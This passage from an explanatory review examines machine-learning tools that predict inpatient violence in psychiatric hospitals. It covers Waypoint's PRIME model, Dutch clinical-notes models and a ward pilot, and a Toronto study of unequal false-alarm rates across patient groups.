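The team also tried two simpler methods on the same data, summarised over three to seven days: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and a feedforward neural network, which does not track the order of events. Their AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The records included past incidents, which the researchers describe as one of the most informative inputs. Even a rule that flagged everyone involved in an incident the day before should do better than chance.

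The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the AUC from yes/no flags, a problem that also affects the DASA. The simpler models flagged almost no one, with sensitivities between 2% and 8%. If their specificity was close to 100%, an AUC calculated this way would be between 0.51 and 0.54, which matches the published figures. Models trained on rare events seldom assign anyone a risk above 50%, so a 50% threshold flags almost no one. The same models might have ranked patients quite well by predicted probability.

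The paper therefore doesn't show that a hospital needs a recurrent network. A simpler model would be easier for staff to question and for another hospital to maintain.

### Past incidents and vital signs

The researchers used integrated gradients to find out which inputs influenced the forecasts. This method moves the inputs in small steps from a neutral starting point to the patient's actual values and adds up each input's effect on the forecast along the way. Sixteen of the 40 inputs accounted for about 80% of the total influence. Among the inputs covering incidents and hospital stay, length of stay had the most influence, followed by past incidents and any event in the previous 24 hours.

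Past incidents help predict new ones because a minority of patients have most of the events. In 2024, 266 of the 900 patients accounted for all 2,106 events, an average of about eight each, so much of PRIME's AUC may come from identifying those patients.

PRIME was much weaker for patients with no incidents in the training data. Its AUC for them was 0.62, about the same as the BVC's at Kofoedsminde and better than the DASA's 0.50 for the same patients. These are the people about whom staff most need a warning, and PRIME could barely distinguish their dangerous days from their safe ones, although Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this performance as strong.

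Pulse, blood pressure and oxygen saturation all had some influence on PRIME's predictions, but the researchers call it relatively modest. They don't report retraining the model without these vital signs, so we don't know how much accuracy it would lose.

This doesn't contradict the Dutch wristband study, in which heart rate rose during the 20 minutes before an incident, because PRIME uses daily averages. Even if a hospital measured a patient's pulse continuously, a rise from 75 to 120 beats per minute for 20 minutes would increase that day's average by less than one. PRIME's results suggest only that daily averages of routine vital signs are poor predictors of incidents the next day.

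Among the demographic inputs, being recorded as heterosexual and being male had the largest influence. The influence of sexual orientation is odd, and may reflect differences in how completely staff filled in the forms. In 2024 the records listed 40% of patients' orientation as "other", so many that the category probably includes people whose orientation nobody had recorded. A pattern based on how staff fill in forms could disappear when a hospital changes its paperwork, and it wouldn't carry over to another hospital.

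### Black and First Nations patients

PRIME missed a larger share of events among Black and First Nations patients than among white patients.

| Group | Patients in the 2024 test | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 570 | 0.84 | 38% |
| Other racial identities | 238 | 0.81 | 27% |
| First Nations | 19 | 0.80 | 16% |
| Black | 73 | 0.69 | 16% |

PRIME would miss about 84 of every 100 events among Black patients, compared with 62 of every 100 among white patients. If flagged patients get extra time with a nurse or a review of their care, Black patients would be less likely to get that help before a crisis.

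The figures for First Nations patients are very uncertain. If the same proportion of First Nations patients as of all patients had an incident, only five or six did, and one person with many incidents could determine the result. The lower AUC for Black patients is statistically significant, according to the paper.

Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how few of these patients were in the training data, and plan to adjust the data and the training method. This may help, but it won't be enough if staff record the same behaviour differently depending on a patient's race. The paper also doesn't give the false alarm rate for each group, so readers can't tell which groups would be wrongly flagged more often. A Toronto study discussed later examined this.

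PRIME also did slightly worse in the forensic programme than on the ordinary wards, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.83 and a sensitivity of 27% against 34%. The forensic figures are the relevant ones for secure units.

### A live pilot on four wards

The paper describes a live pilot as the next step, but Waypoint had already piloted an early-warning system that was probably PRIME or a closely related model. *Waypoint develops AI-powered early warning system for mental health* (Tollinsky, November 2025) reports on five to six months of use in four 20-bed units. The article doesn't name the model, but it describes the same hospital and team and similar training data. The team had also presented a conference abstract in April 2025, *The Development and Piloting of a Machine Learning Prediction Alerting System* (Velasquez, Smith and colleagues).

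During the pilot, staff emailed the results to doctors, who usually reviewed the care plan of anyone the system had flagged. They might then adjust the patient's medication, arrange more time with nurses or offer more enjoyable activities. Waypoint had listed similar possible responses in an earlier announcement, including one-to-one engagement, help with coping skills and closer monitoring. The hospital had also hoped for up to 72 hours' warning, but PRIME predicts 24 hours ahead.

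About a third of flagged patients had an adverse event within 24 hours, a PPV slightly above the estimate for the 2024 test. Andrea Waddell, the psychiatrist who leads the project, told Tollinsky that doctors found this acceptable because checking on the few flagged patients wasn't too much work. Staff may have prevented the event in some of the apparent false alarms.

Waddell also said the model was about 98% accurate at identifying low-risk patients. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every patient low-risk every day would have been right 95.6% of the time at the 2024 base rate.

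We can roughly estimate the pilot's sensitivity from its PPV of a third and its 98% accuracy among unflagged patients. If the pilot wards had the same base rate as the 2024 data, sensitivity was about 58%, nearly double the test result, but if the base rate was 2.8%, it was only 30%. Tollinsky gives no base rate, so we can't tell whether the system worked better on the wards than on old records.

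In the pilot, the system flagged a patient on the day they were due to go home, and the doctor cancelled the discharge. Tollinsky presents this as a success that avoided a possible adverse outcome. That may be right, but nobody can know what would have happened, and two out of three flags in the pilot were followed by no event within a day. If the system was PRIME, it had no data on how patients fare at home, because PRIME was trained only on events recorded inside the hospital. A flag might justify talking to a patient again before they leave, but it is weak grounds for keeping them in hospital.

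Waypoint planned to show the alerts in its electronic records, test in a clinical trial whether they improve patients' outcomes, and extend the system to the whole hospital by early spring 2026. As of late 2026, it does not appear to have published any trial results or confirmed that the wider rollout took place.

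## A violence score on the ward: the Dutch clinical-notes algorithm and a pilot

PRIME's inputs were mostly ratings and measurements that fit into a table, but staff record much of what they know about a patient in sentences, such as a note that he paced outside the office, turned down his tablets and snapped at a nurse. *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) used such notes to predict violence at two Dutch hospitals. In 2022 a Dutch hospital tried a daily score of this kind in two clinics, and a researcher watched what staff did with it.

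### From sentences to a score

Menger and colleagues studied 3,189 admissions to the psychiatry department of Utrecht's university hospital and 3,253 to a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area, excluding its forensic and long-stay wards. For each admission, they used the notes nurses and psychiatrists wrote from four weeks before admission to the end of the first day, typically about 2,000 words. The software predicted whether staff would report the patient for threatening or attacking another person during the rest of the first four weeks. Staff made such reports for 9.1% of admissions in Utrecht and just under 8% in Rotterdam.

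In the first step, an algorithm called paragraph2vec converts each text in a large collection of the hospital's notes into a long list of numbers, adjusting the lists until similar texts have similar lists. Because it takes account of word order and context, it can in principle distinguish "aggressive" from "not aggressive". This step uses no information about which patients became violent.

The second step uses a support vector machine, a method also used in the wristband study. It treats each list as a point in space and finds the boundary that best separates the admissions with violence from those without. A new patient's score depends on which side of the boundary their notes fall on and how far they are from it.

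Menger and colleagues acknowledge that scores produced this way are hard to explain. To get some idea of what the notes contained, they separately checked the 1,000 most common words and two-word phrases. In Utrecht, "aggressive", "reacts", "offered" and "angry" were among the terms most consistently linked to later violence, while "dejected" and "voluntary status" were linked to less violence. No term strongly predicted violence by itself. The highest correlation was 0.17, where 1 would be perfect.

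Some patients had already been violent when the software made its prediction. Staff reported 90 incidents within 24 hours of admission in Utrecht and 42 in Rotterdam. These didn't count as outcomes, but the notes presumably described them, which would have made some of the later incidents easier to predict.

### When the hospitals swapped models

The researchers first trained a separate model at each hospital and tested it on patients there whose notes had not been used in training. Then they tested each model on patients at the other hospital. The PPVs in the table come from the paper's counts of correct and false flags.

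| Model | Tested in | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.797 | 33.4% | 93.5% | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.764 | 33.6% | 94.7% | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.722 | 24.8% | 92.5% | 25% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.643 | 13.4% | 92.9% | 13% |

At its own site, each model flagged a third of the patients who became violent, and a third of the patients it flagged became violent. The Utrecht model did far worse in Rotterdam. Patients it flagged there were 1.9 times as likely to become violent as those it didn't, compared with 6.3 times for Rotterdam's own model.

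On a ward of 20 newly admitted patients, one or two would become violent within four weeks, and a model developed at another site would flag one or two. On most such wards, none of the flagged patients would become violent. Across 100 such patients, the Rotterdam model used in Utrecht would flag about nine, two of them correctly, and miss seven of the nine who became violent. The Utrecht model used in Rotterdam would flag about eight, one of them correctly, and also miss about seven.

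Staff could identify more violent patients by lowering the threshold. But if scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in earlier examples, identifying 80% of the violent patients with a model trained elsewhere would mean flagging 11 of the 20 patients in Utrecht and 13 in Rotterdam. That many flags would do little to help staff decide whom to see first.

*Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* (Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) reverses sensitivity and specificity for these results, listing the swapped models with a sensitivity of about 93% and specificities of 25% and 13%. A tool with those figures would flag 15 to 17 patients in 20 and miss few who became violent. In the original paper's counts, however, the Rotterdam model flagged only 72 of the 290 Utrecht admissions that led to violence. The error doesn't affect Watts and colleagues' pooled results,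 which leave this study out. It may have come from the original paper, where Menger and colleagues mix up the two terms once in their discussion.

The swap was also an easier test for the models than real use would be. The researchers balanced misses against false alarms, and in each test the number of flags almost exactly equalled the number of violent admissions, with 289 flags for 290 violent admissions in Utrecht and 246 for 247 in Rotterdam. A hospital that borrowed a model wouldn't know beforehand how many of its patients would become violent, so it could easily flag far more or far fewer admissions than turned out to be violent.

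### Why notes transfer badly

Rotterdam's patients were 12 years older on average than those at the other hospital, more of them were men, and nearly four times as large a share had a diagnosis related to drugs or alcohol. Any prediction model faces differences of that kind, but using clinical notes adds further problems.

Staff at different hospitals describe the same events in different words, and the wording at one hospital can change over time. Utrecht's list of predictive terms includes "colleague" and "door", while Rotterdam's has "staff" and "office". Utrecht's list also included "ibs", the abbreviation for an emergency detention order. Dutch law replaced that order in 2020, so a model that relied on the term would have lost a predictor without anyone changing the software.

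The incident reports differ too. Both hospitals require staff to report every violent incident, but Menger and colleagues acknowledge that wards don't all report alike. In Utrecht, 68% of recorded incidents happened in the first four weeks of an admission, compared with 49% in Rotterdam, although the typical stay was about the same length. This difference may reflect the patients or the reporting. If staff at one hospital report threats and staff at the other mostly report physical attacks, the two models predict different things.

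Notes also contain what staff already suspect. Rotterdam's list includes "danger aggression" and "seclusion room", and Utrecht's includes "emergency medication". *Broken glass in the clinic* (Carboni, 2024), a doctoral thesis on AI in Dutch healthcare, suggests that "colleague" probably predicts violence because nurses take one along when they approach an aggressive patient. The score from a model trained on such notes therefore partly reflects staff's own worries. Menger and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it combines clinicians' experience with statistics. The score could help a doctor who has never met the patient, but the nurse who wrote the note learns less from it. If nurses at another hospital worry about different things or record their worries differently, the model also loses some of the information it relied on.

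Suspicion can also be unfair. *The Point of View of a Sentiment* (2024) warns that negative language in clinical notes threatens the fair use of AI systems that process them. If one nurse describes a patient as "threatening", such a system could keep flagging that patient after staff have forgotten the reason.

### Training on several hospitals' notes

One remedy is to train a single model on notes from many hospitals, but privacy rules usually stop hospitals from pooling their records. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its notes on site. A central server sends the same untrained model to each hospital, which trains it on its own notes and returns only the adjusted weights. The server averages the weights, sends out the new version, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

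Borger, Mosteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Violence Incident Prediction in a Simulated Cross-institutional Psychiatric Setting*, tested this with notes from Utrecht. The federated model had an AUC of 0.765, the same as a model trained on all the notes together. It flagged 200 of the 856 admissions held back for testing, and 58 of those patients became violent. It missed another 41 who also became violent.

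Keeping the notes apart therefore barely reduced accuracy. But the two "hospitals" were groups of wards in one department, with the adult acute ward standing in for one and the other three wards for the second. When Borger and colleagues tested each group's model on the other group, the AUC was only 0.02 and 0.06 lower than that of that group's own model. Between the real hospitals, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.12. The researchers had also used notes from all the wards, including the test notes, to train the step that turns text into numbers, which would have reduced the effect of differences in wording. They say a real application would have to train that step separately too. They did not test whether federated learning can make a notes model work at a hospital that took no part in the training.

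More advanced language models may handle wording better. A 2024 American study by Dobbins and colleagues predicted violence from clinical notes using BERT, a Google model that interprets each word in the context of its sentence. The model's AUC was 0.78, about the same as the Dutch models achieved in the hospitals where they were trained. Larger models may well do better, but they would still learn from the incidents staff chose to report.

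### The 2025 review

The swap test is unusual because most researchers never test their model on data from elsewhere. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of complex machine-learning models, covering criminal violence as well as violence in hospital. (The review includes an earlier study by Menger's group, but not the 2019 paper with the swap.) Only three of the studies included external validation, and none of these predicted violence by inpatients. The AUC fell in all three, including a drop from 0.85 to 0.69 for an American model of violent reoffending within six months.

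The reviewers judged 31 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that the methods could easily have made a model look better than it is. Often the studies had too little data. A model with many inputs and few violent patients can fit the quirks of those few, so the guidelines the reviewers used set a minimum of 20 events per input for models like these. Half the models had fewer than ten events per input. A Canadian model of inpatient violence had 67 inputs and only 26 events, and its reported AUC was 0.91. Only eight studies reported any measure of calibration.

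Kozhevnikova and colleagues do not recommend using any current model. Fazel (2026), the review's senior author, was more hopeful in *Violence risk prediction in psychiatry*, a conference abstract published in July 2026. Fazel refers to promising findings for newer models that developers have already turned into clinical tools, and thinks guidelines could include them. The two positions are compatible because the review covered only models whose workings are hard to inspect, while the abstract covers prediction models in general. Fazel still wants research on whether and how the new tools improve clinicians' decisions, which accuracy figures don't measure.

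### From the published model to the pilot

In *Doubt or punish*, Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues (2024) studied such decisions during a three-month pilot of a violence algorithm at a Dutch general psychiatric hospital. Carboni's thesis describes the study more fully. She spent 50 hours in two acute clinics, attending handovers and sitting in the nurses' stations, and interviewed the data scientist who built the algorithm. The larger clinic had three locked wards of eight to ten rooms each and four isolation cells. In the smaller clinic, the hospital tried the algorithm on one ward for patients who were calmer but not ready to go home.

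The algorithm was probably developed from the 2019 model, but it was not the same software. The hospital's data scientists already had access to the original, which Carboni doesn't name in order to keep the hospital anonymous. She gives six of the new version's predictive terms: "aggressive", "reacts", "offered", "angry", "emergency medications" and "colleague". All six are among the 20 leading terms in Menger's Utrecht data, but only "aggressive" is among the 20 for Rotterdam. However, Carboni describes the original as predicting violence over two weeks, while the published model covered four.

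The hospital retrained the model to predict violence in the next 24 hours, a more useful period for ward staff. It also switched to simpler methods. A "bag of words" records which words occur in a note but not their order, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Menger's group had reported earlier that paragraph2vec worked better than a bag of words for this task.

The shorter horizon made good incident reports more important, but the hospital didn't have them. Egher, Carboni and Wehrens (2025), in *The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise*, report that the training data consisted of notes and incident reports from 2017 to 2019. Nurses were supposed to report violence through an online form, but they rarely did. During the pilot, after staff had agreed to report threats and attacks, a nurse came back to the office, said a new patient had just spat in his face,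 and carried on with his paperwork. In the training data, a note might mention throwing or hitting on a day with no reported incident, so the software learned that such notes could precede a peaceful day. The data scientist called the reports "a bad outcome indicator". She said managers had chosen violence as the topic mainly because a model was available.

### What staff saw

Each morning before handover, the clinics received a spreadsheet that ranked patients by risk and gave each a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag. The spreadsheet included no reasons for the scores. In the smaller clinic, all staff received it. In the larger one, only the psychiatrist and the clinic's coordinator did, because of a concern that the scores might be self-fulfilling, since nurses who expect trouble from a patient may treat the patient in a way that causes it.

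Managers wanted staff to discuss the scores at handover and eventually to use them instead of the BVC. Nurses had reasons to welcome that, since some refused to fill in the checklist and others described it as a box-ticking exercise with a lot of copying and pasting. They said they scored it at the end of a shift, after they had dealt with whatever had happened. These habits may also explain part of the checklist's poor results at Kofoedsminde, where staff also filled it in at the end of a shift.

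According to Egher and colleagues, the nurses were curious about the algorithm at first and sometimes amused by it. Some tried to work out how the wording of their notes affected the scores. If the hospital had kept the system, those nurses could have learned, intentionally or not, to write notes that raised or lowered a patient's score.

Over the three months, the algorithm flagged patients on more than 500 patient-days when the BVC score was below 3, or five or six times a day across the two clinics. Carboni treats these flags as a sign of a more punitive approach and refers to a disproportionate number of false positives. But some of the flags may have been correct, since the checklist missed most severe incidents at Kofoedsminde. If one in ten of the 500 flags preceded violence, the algorithm gave about 50 warnings that the checklist's high-risk threshold did not, but if only one in a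 hundred did, it gave five, along with 495 false alarms. Carboni did not set out to measure the algorithm's accuracy, and too few incidents were reported for the hospital to measure it reliably.

### When staff doubted the score

Carboni saw no sign that staff ever changed their minds because of a score. When a score differed from their own view of a patient, they assumed the score was wrong. At one handover, the scores came up only towards the end, when a nurse said it was odd that two patients were ranked second and fourth. He put the fourth patient's ranking down to personality, since the man spent a lot of time in his room. On another day, he dismissed the ranking of the top patient, who had asked to be kept apart from the group, because he thought the request had nothing to do with violence.

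The same nurse suspected that the software counted the word "aggressive" even when the note read "not aggressive". This is plausible, because a method that uses only single words can't distinguish the two. A patient whose notes repeatedly recorded no aggression might therefore score higher. The older, more complicated method was designed to account for such negations.

His other objections are less convincing. A patient who asks to be separated from the group may be trying to avoid a fight. Nobody checked what happened to these patients afterwards, so we don't know whether the nurse or the algorithm was right.

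The head of one clinic, himself a nurse, gave a more general reason for the mistrust. He said that written notes leave out part of what happened, and nurses add the rest in person at handover. They may mention that a patient was upset after a relative's visit, or show with a gesture or an expression how he behaved. The software had none of this information. A raised voice could be a sign of anger, or of low blood sugar in a patient who needed a snack.

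### Isolation and sedation

No one mentioned the scores in the discussions of isolation and sedation that Carboni observed. But she spent little time with psychiatrists outside handovers and rounds, so she might not have noticed if one had looked at the spreadsheet before changing a prescription.

Staff based these decisions on what they saw and how they interpreted it. On one morning round, a woman in an isolation cell became upset when a psychiatrist offered her medication. She took the pills, then threw her cup of water to the floor, soaking a nurse's foot. Staff ended the conversation and locked the door. Even so, they agreed that she was much calmer than before, and planned to see how the evening went and perhaps move her back to the ward the next day. A system that counted thrown objects might have prolonged her isolation.

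Nurses also changed checklist scores when they disagreed with the response a score called for. One patient sometimes kicked a door or threw an ashtray, and over a shift these acts added up to a BVC score of 6. The clinic's protocol was to isolate patients with that score. The nurses regarded the acts as separate moments of rebellion, so they gave him medication instead of isolating him, and later lowered the score.

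Altering the scores is bad for research, because anyone who later uses them to test the checklist will be testing an edited version, but it may have been good for the patient. The nurses could alter a checklist score because they had produced it and knew which behaviour each point stood for. They would have lost that ability with the algorithm, whose score they could only accept or ignore.

Carboni and colleagues argue that if such decisions draw on a system that flags patients before any warning signs appear, care will almost inevitably become more punitive. The risk is real on a ward where staff are expected to isolate patients with high scores. But their conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because no score in the pilot is known to have led to a restriction. In the Swiss trial described earlier, staff received a list of possible responses that began with milder measures, and coercion fell.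 Some staff in the Dutch clinics were uneasy about isolation and hoped earlier warnings would let them phase it out, though Carboni expects that this would have meant more sedation.

At the final evaluation meetings, the hospital discussed the pilot with staff and a patients' council. Nurses accepted Carboni's observation that hardly anyone had used the scores, while a senior psychiatrist was defensive about it. The research team then held separate focus groups with professionals, managers and patients. Neither Carboni's thesis nor the later article reports that the hospital adopted the algorithm.

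### Little basis for disagreeing

Hospitals often promise that a clinician will stay "in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the software's output before anyone acts on it. The pilot met that condition, and staff overruled the software whenever they disagreed with it. This protected patients from false alarms, but staff would also have dismissed correct warnings about patients they weren't worried about. Those warnings were the main thing the algorithm could have added to what nurses already knew.

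The nurses had good grounds for trusting their own view of a patient they knew well, but almost none for judging the score. They couldn't see which words had raised it, how often similar scores had been right, or whether a patient whose flag they had dismissed last week had gone on to hit someone. A clinician who accepted every flag would have lacked the same information. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes the resulting problem, which is that clinicians remain responsible for a conclusion shaped by a contribution they cannot inspect.

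It would be unsafe to assume that staff elsewhere would be equally sceptical. The nurses Carboni watched were mostly dealing with patients they saw every day, and the algorithm was new, optional and often visibly odd. But both clinics were short of nurses, and called in temporary workers each day who did not know the patients and had little or no experience of aggression. Nurses told Carboni that even the unpopular checklist was useful when a ward was busy and they needed to understand quickly what was going on. A ranked list would be most tempting at such times, and a temporary worker would have no memory of the patient to set against it. (Experiments on automation bias, covered in a later section, test how readily clinicians follow wrong advice.)

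Who reviews the score, and how, matters to patients. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, some participants feared that an alert would lead clinicians to overreact by readmitting them or increasing their medication. "I just don't want to be sectioned again," said one, using the British term for being detained in hospital. People who trusted clinicians to weigh an alert against other evidence, including what the patient told them, seemed less afraid. A temporary worker who has never met the patient can still ask how they are before deciding what the score means.

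## Who is wrongly flagged: the Toronto fairness study

If staff expect trouble from some patients more readily than from others, a model trained on their records may reproduce that bias. Researchers at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH), the Toronto hospital where Moscovici and colleagues tested the DASA, checked their own model for this problem. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* (March 2026) compares the model's errors across patient groups.

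The team used the records of 17,703 people who received acute care between January 2016 and May 2022. The records cover 42,719 observation days, or two to three per patient, so the results mostly describe people who had just arrived. The inputs included nurses' DASA scores. The team compared seven kinds of model and chose a random forest, which the Dutch pilot also used.

The model had an AUC of 0.81, a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 95%. Its F1 score implies a PPV of about 16%, so roughly five in six flags were false alarms. The PPV is higher than the DASA's 4% at the same hospital, mainly because recorded incidents were more common in these data, at about 3% of observation days. At the DASA study's 0.7% base rate, the new model's PPV would also be about 4%.

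### False alarms by group

The table shows the false-alarm rate (the share of uneventful days that the model flagged) for the groups that differed most and the groups they are usually compared with. The PPVs are calculated from each group's F1 score and sensitivity.

| Group | Patients with a recorded incident | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.6% | 4.0% | 31% | 16% |
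| Black | 7.1% | 6.9% | 28% | 14% |
| Middle Eastern | 6.7% | 8.0% | 38% | 17% |
| Women | 3.3% | 4.3% | 34% | 17% |
| Men | 5.0% | 5.4% | 32% | 17% |
| Came to hospital by themselves | 1.7% | 3.3% | 32% | 20% |
| Came with police | 8.3% | 9.4% | 42% | 17% |
| Own their home | 2.9% | 3.3% | 29% | 18% |
| Supportive housing | 4.3% | 5.0% | 23% | 10% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 6.5% | 8.3% | 46% | 15% |

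Over 1,000 uneventful days, the model would wrongly flag people who came with police 94 times, and people who came by themselves 33 times. For Black patients it would raise 69 false alarms, compared with 40 for white patients. (PRIME made the opposite error, missing a larger share of events among Black patients.)

The team also compared false-alarm rates by race and gender together. Middle Eastern men had the highest rate of any group, at 9.3%. The rate for Middle Eastern women was 3.7%, close to the 3.5% for white women, and a comparison by race alone would have hidden this difference between Middle Eastern men and women. The rate was 7.6% for Black men and 5.9% for Black women. Black women therefore had a higher rate than white men (4.4%), which a comparison by gender alone would not have shown.

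Some of these groups are small. Only 37 Middle Eastern patients had a recorded incident in the whole dataset, so the sensitivity for them is very uncertain. The false-alarm rates are more reliable because they come from days without an incident, which are far more common. Staff also had not recorded race for 17% of patients, housing for 21% or how the person arrived for 29%.

### Equal PPV, unequal false alarms

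Flags for white, Black and Middle Eastern patients were correct about equally often, at 14% to 17%. A hospital that checked only this figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), would conclude that the model treated these groups much the same, and would miss the differences in their false-alarm rates.

Both would be right. Suppose, for example, that a tool covers 1,000 patient-days in each of two groups, and staff record 40 incidents in group A and 20 in group B. The tool catches half the incidents in each group, and one in five of its flags is correct.

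| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 80 | 40 |
| Uneventful days | 960 | 980 |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.3% | 4.1% |

The tool flags group A twice as often because group A has twice as many incidents. At the same PPV, twice as many flags means twice as many false alarms. Group A also has slightly fewer days without an incident, so its false positive rate is slightly more than double.

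Group A's false-alarm rate would fall to 4.1% if the tool raised only about 39 false alarms there. If it still caught 20 incidents, its PPV for group A would rise to 34%, and the PPVs would no longer match. To keep the PPV at 20%, it could catch only about 10 of the 40 incidents, half its sensitivity for group B. A tool that made no errors would avoid this problem because it would raise no false alarms for anyone.

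The general formula comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

false-alarm rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both groups. Under the formula, both could be true because recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants.

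The formula explains most of the gap in false-alarm rates between Black and white patients in the Toronto study. The published figures imply that staff recorded incidents on about 4.0% of Black patients' observation days and 2.5% of white patients'. If the model had the same PPV and sensitivity for both groups, that difference would give Black patients a false-alarm rate of about 6.5%, close to the actual 6.9%.

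The model was worse at predicting the behavior of people in supportive housing, which includes group homes and nursing homes, than that of home owners. People in supportive housing had more false alarms, more missed incidents and a lower PPV, at about 10%, and these results cannot be justified by the formula.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most when a flag prompts a second look, and equal false-alarm rates when it leads to detention. On a ward, if a flag brings extra time with a nurse, the main unfairness would be to patients who are missed; if it leads to seclusion, it would be to those wrongly flagged.

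All of this assumes that the recorded rates of violence are accurate. If Black patients really were violent more often, perhaps because they reached hospital later and more unwell, their higher false-alarm rate would result from imperfect prediction. But if staff were quicker to see or record violence by Black patients, the model would reproduce that error.

### Nurses' ratings at the same hospital

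An earlier CAMH study tested staff's own judgement. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) examined 12,650 acute stays between 2016 and 2022 by 7,424 patients, all admitted through the emergency department. Nurses there used the DASA to rate patients' risk of violence over the next 24 hours, and the researchers compared the ratings with the incidents that followed.

According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), risk ratings correctly predicted whether a patient would be violent in 76% of cases. Most of these were patients who were rated low risk and were not violent during their stay. Ratings were correct much less often for Black patients, people who arrived with police and people in supportive or unstable housing.

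Among patients who did not become violent, nurses were more likely to give a high rating to Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients than to white patients, and to men than to women, before adjustment for other factors. When Dharma and colleagues adjusted for all the factors together, these differences shrank or were no longer statistically significant. Arrival with police still about doubled the likelihood of a high rating in this group (risk ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). Patients with bipolar, neurodevelopmental or neurocognitive disorders were about three times as likely to have such a rating as patients with depression or anxiety.

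Race can still affect the ratings indirectly. If police are more likely to bring Black people to hospital, and nurses treat a police escort as a sign of danger, then Black patients get more mistaken ratings. Adjusting for police arrival hides this effect in the analysis but doesn't prevent the mistaken ratings. Dharma and colleagues interpret their results this way, and name police admission, housing and severe mental illness as the main causes of the racial differences.

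Some of the ratings that look wrong may have been correct, because staff may have prevented the violence, for instance with medication. If staff stepped in sooner with patients who came with police, more of those patients' ratings would look wrong. The study also used many of the same records as the fairness analysis, so the two results are not independent.

### How bias gets into the records

Bias can begin before the patient reaches the ward. *Stigma, race, and testimonial injustice in mental health detention*, a study based on interviews with British professionals, includes one worker's account of a man who shouted that he would not go to hospital. Two police officers rushed in and restrained him, which the worker thought unnecessary, and he began to fight back. An officer then radioed for help with "a big Black man resisting", and 15 officers came. This is one person's recollection, but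 it shows how a response to expected violence can produce the violence that later appears in the notes.

Once someone is in contact with services, staff decide how to describe them in the notes. *Use of ‘acute behavioural disturbance’ in mental health records* examined how staff at a south London trust used this disputed label for extreme agitation. Among people assessed by acute teams, staff used the label more than twice as often for Black patients as for white ones. The comparison did not account for age or severity of illness, which could explain part of the difference. A model trained on those notes would learn from the label whatever the reason for the difference.

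Staff also choose how to respond. *Ethnic disparities in rapid tranquillisation use* combined 15 studies of 38,622 people and found that inpatients from ethnic minorities were about a third more likely to receive fast-acting sedation. In American emergency departments, staff restrained patients in 9% of visits that began with police transport, compared with 0.5% of all visits, according to figures in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Patient Restraint in Emergency Departments*. Bias does not explain the whole gap, because police bring in people in severe crisis.

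These decisions may become part of the outcome that a model learns to predict. The DASA study at CAMH counted some restraint and seclusion as violent incidents. If the fairness study did the same, a nurse who restrained a frightened man too early would have added to the violence recorded for men like him.

Extra scrutiny can have the same effect even if staff treat everyone identically once an incident happens. Suppose two groups each have 30 real incidents over 1,000 patient-days. Staff watch the first group closely and record 27 of its incidents, but they record only 15 of the second group's. A model trained on these records would rate the first group as almost twice as dangerous. If its flags then led staff to watch that group even more closely, the next records would seem to confirm the prediction.

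Much of what counts as aggression is milder than a severe assault and easier to overlook. *Frequency and severity of aggressive incidents in acute psychiatric wards in Switzerland* checked for missing reports and found that staff under-reported less severe incidents and aggression between patients.

Testing the model on the same hospital's records can't reveal this bias, because a correct flag for an unrecorded incident counts as a false alarm. The measured differences in false-alarm rates between groups could therefore be smaller or larger than the real ones. To find out, researchers would need independent observers to record incidents on a sample of shifts. *Predictive care* (2023), the protocol for CAMH's research on this problem, included observation and interviews in the emergency department to study how bias gets into the data.

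### What a hospital could change

Setting a higher threshold for groups with more false alarms would reduce those false alarms but also lower sensitivity. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, reducing the false-alarm rate for people who came with police from 9.4% to 3.3% would cut sensitivity from 42% to about 24%. Some patients with the same estimated risk would also get different responses. A hospital that wanted to be fair to combined groups, such as Middle Eastern men, would need many thresholds, some based on a handful of incidents.

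Equal false-alarm rates don't guarantee a good model. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a developer could equalise the rates for Black and white defendants by making the predictions for Black defendants worse. In its example, the rates matched once the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57.

Even without race as an input, a model can pick up much of the same information from housing and whether police brought the patient in. Dropping those inputs too could help or do harm. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) offer a rule for models trained on a flawed stand-in for the real outcome. Under this rule, developers should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is linked to a higher chance of the recorded outcome but a lower chance of the true one, or the reverse.

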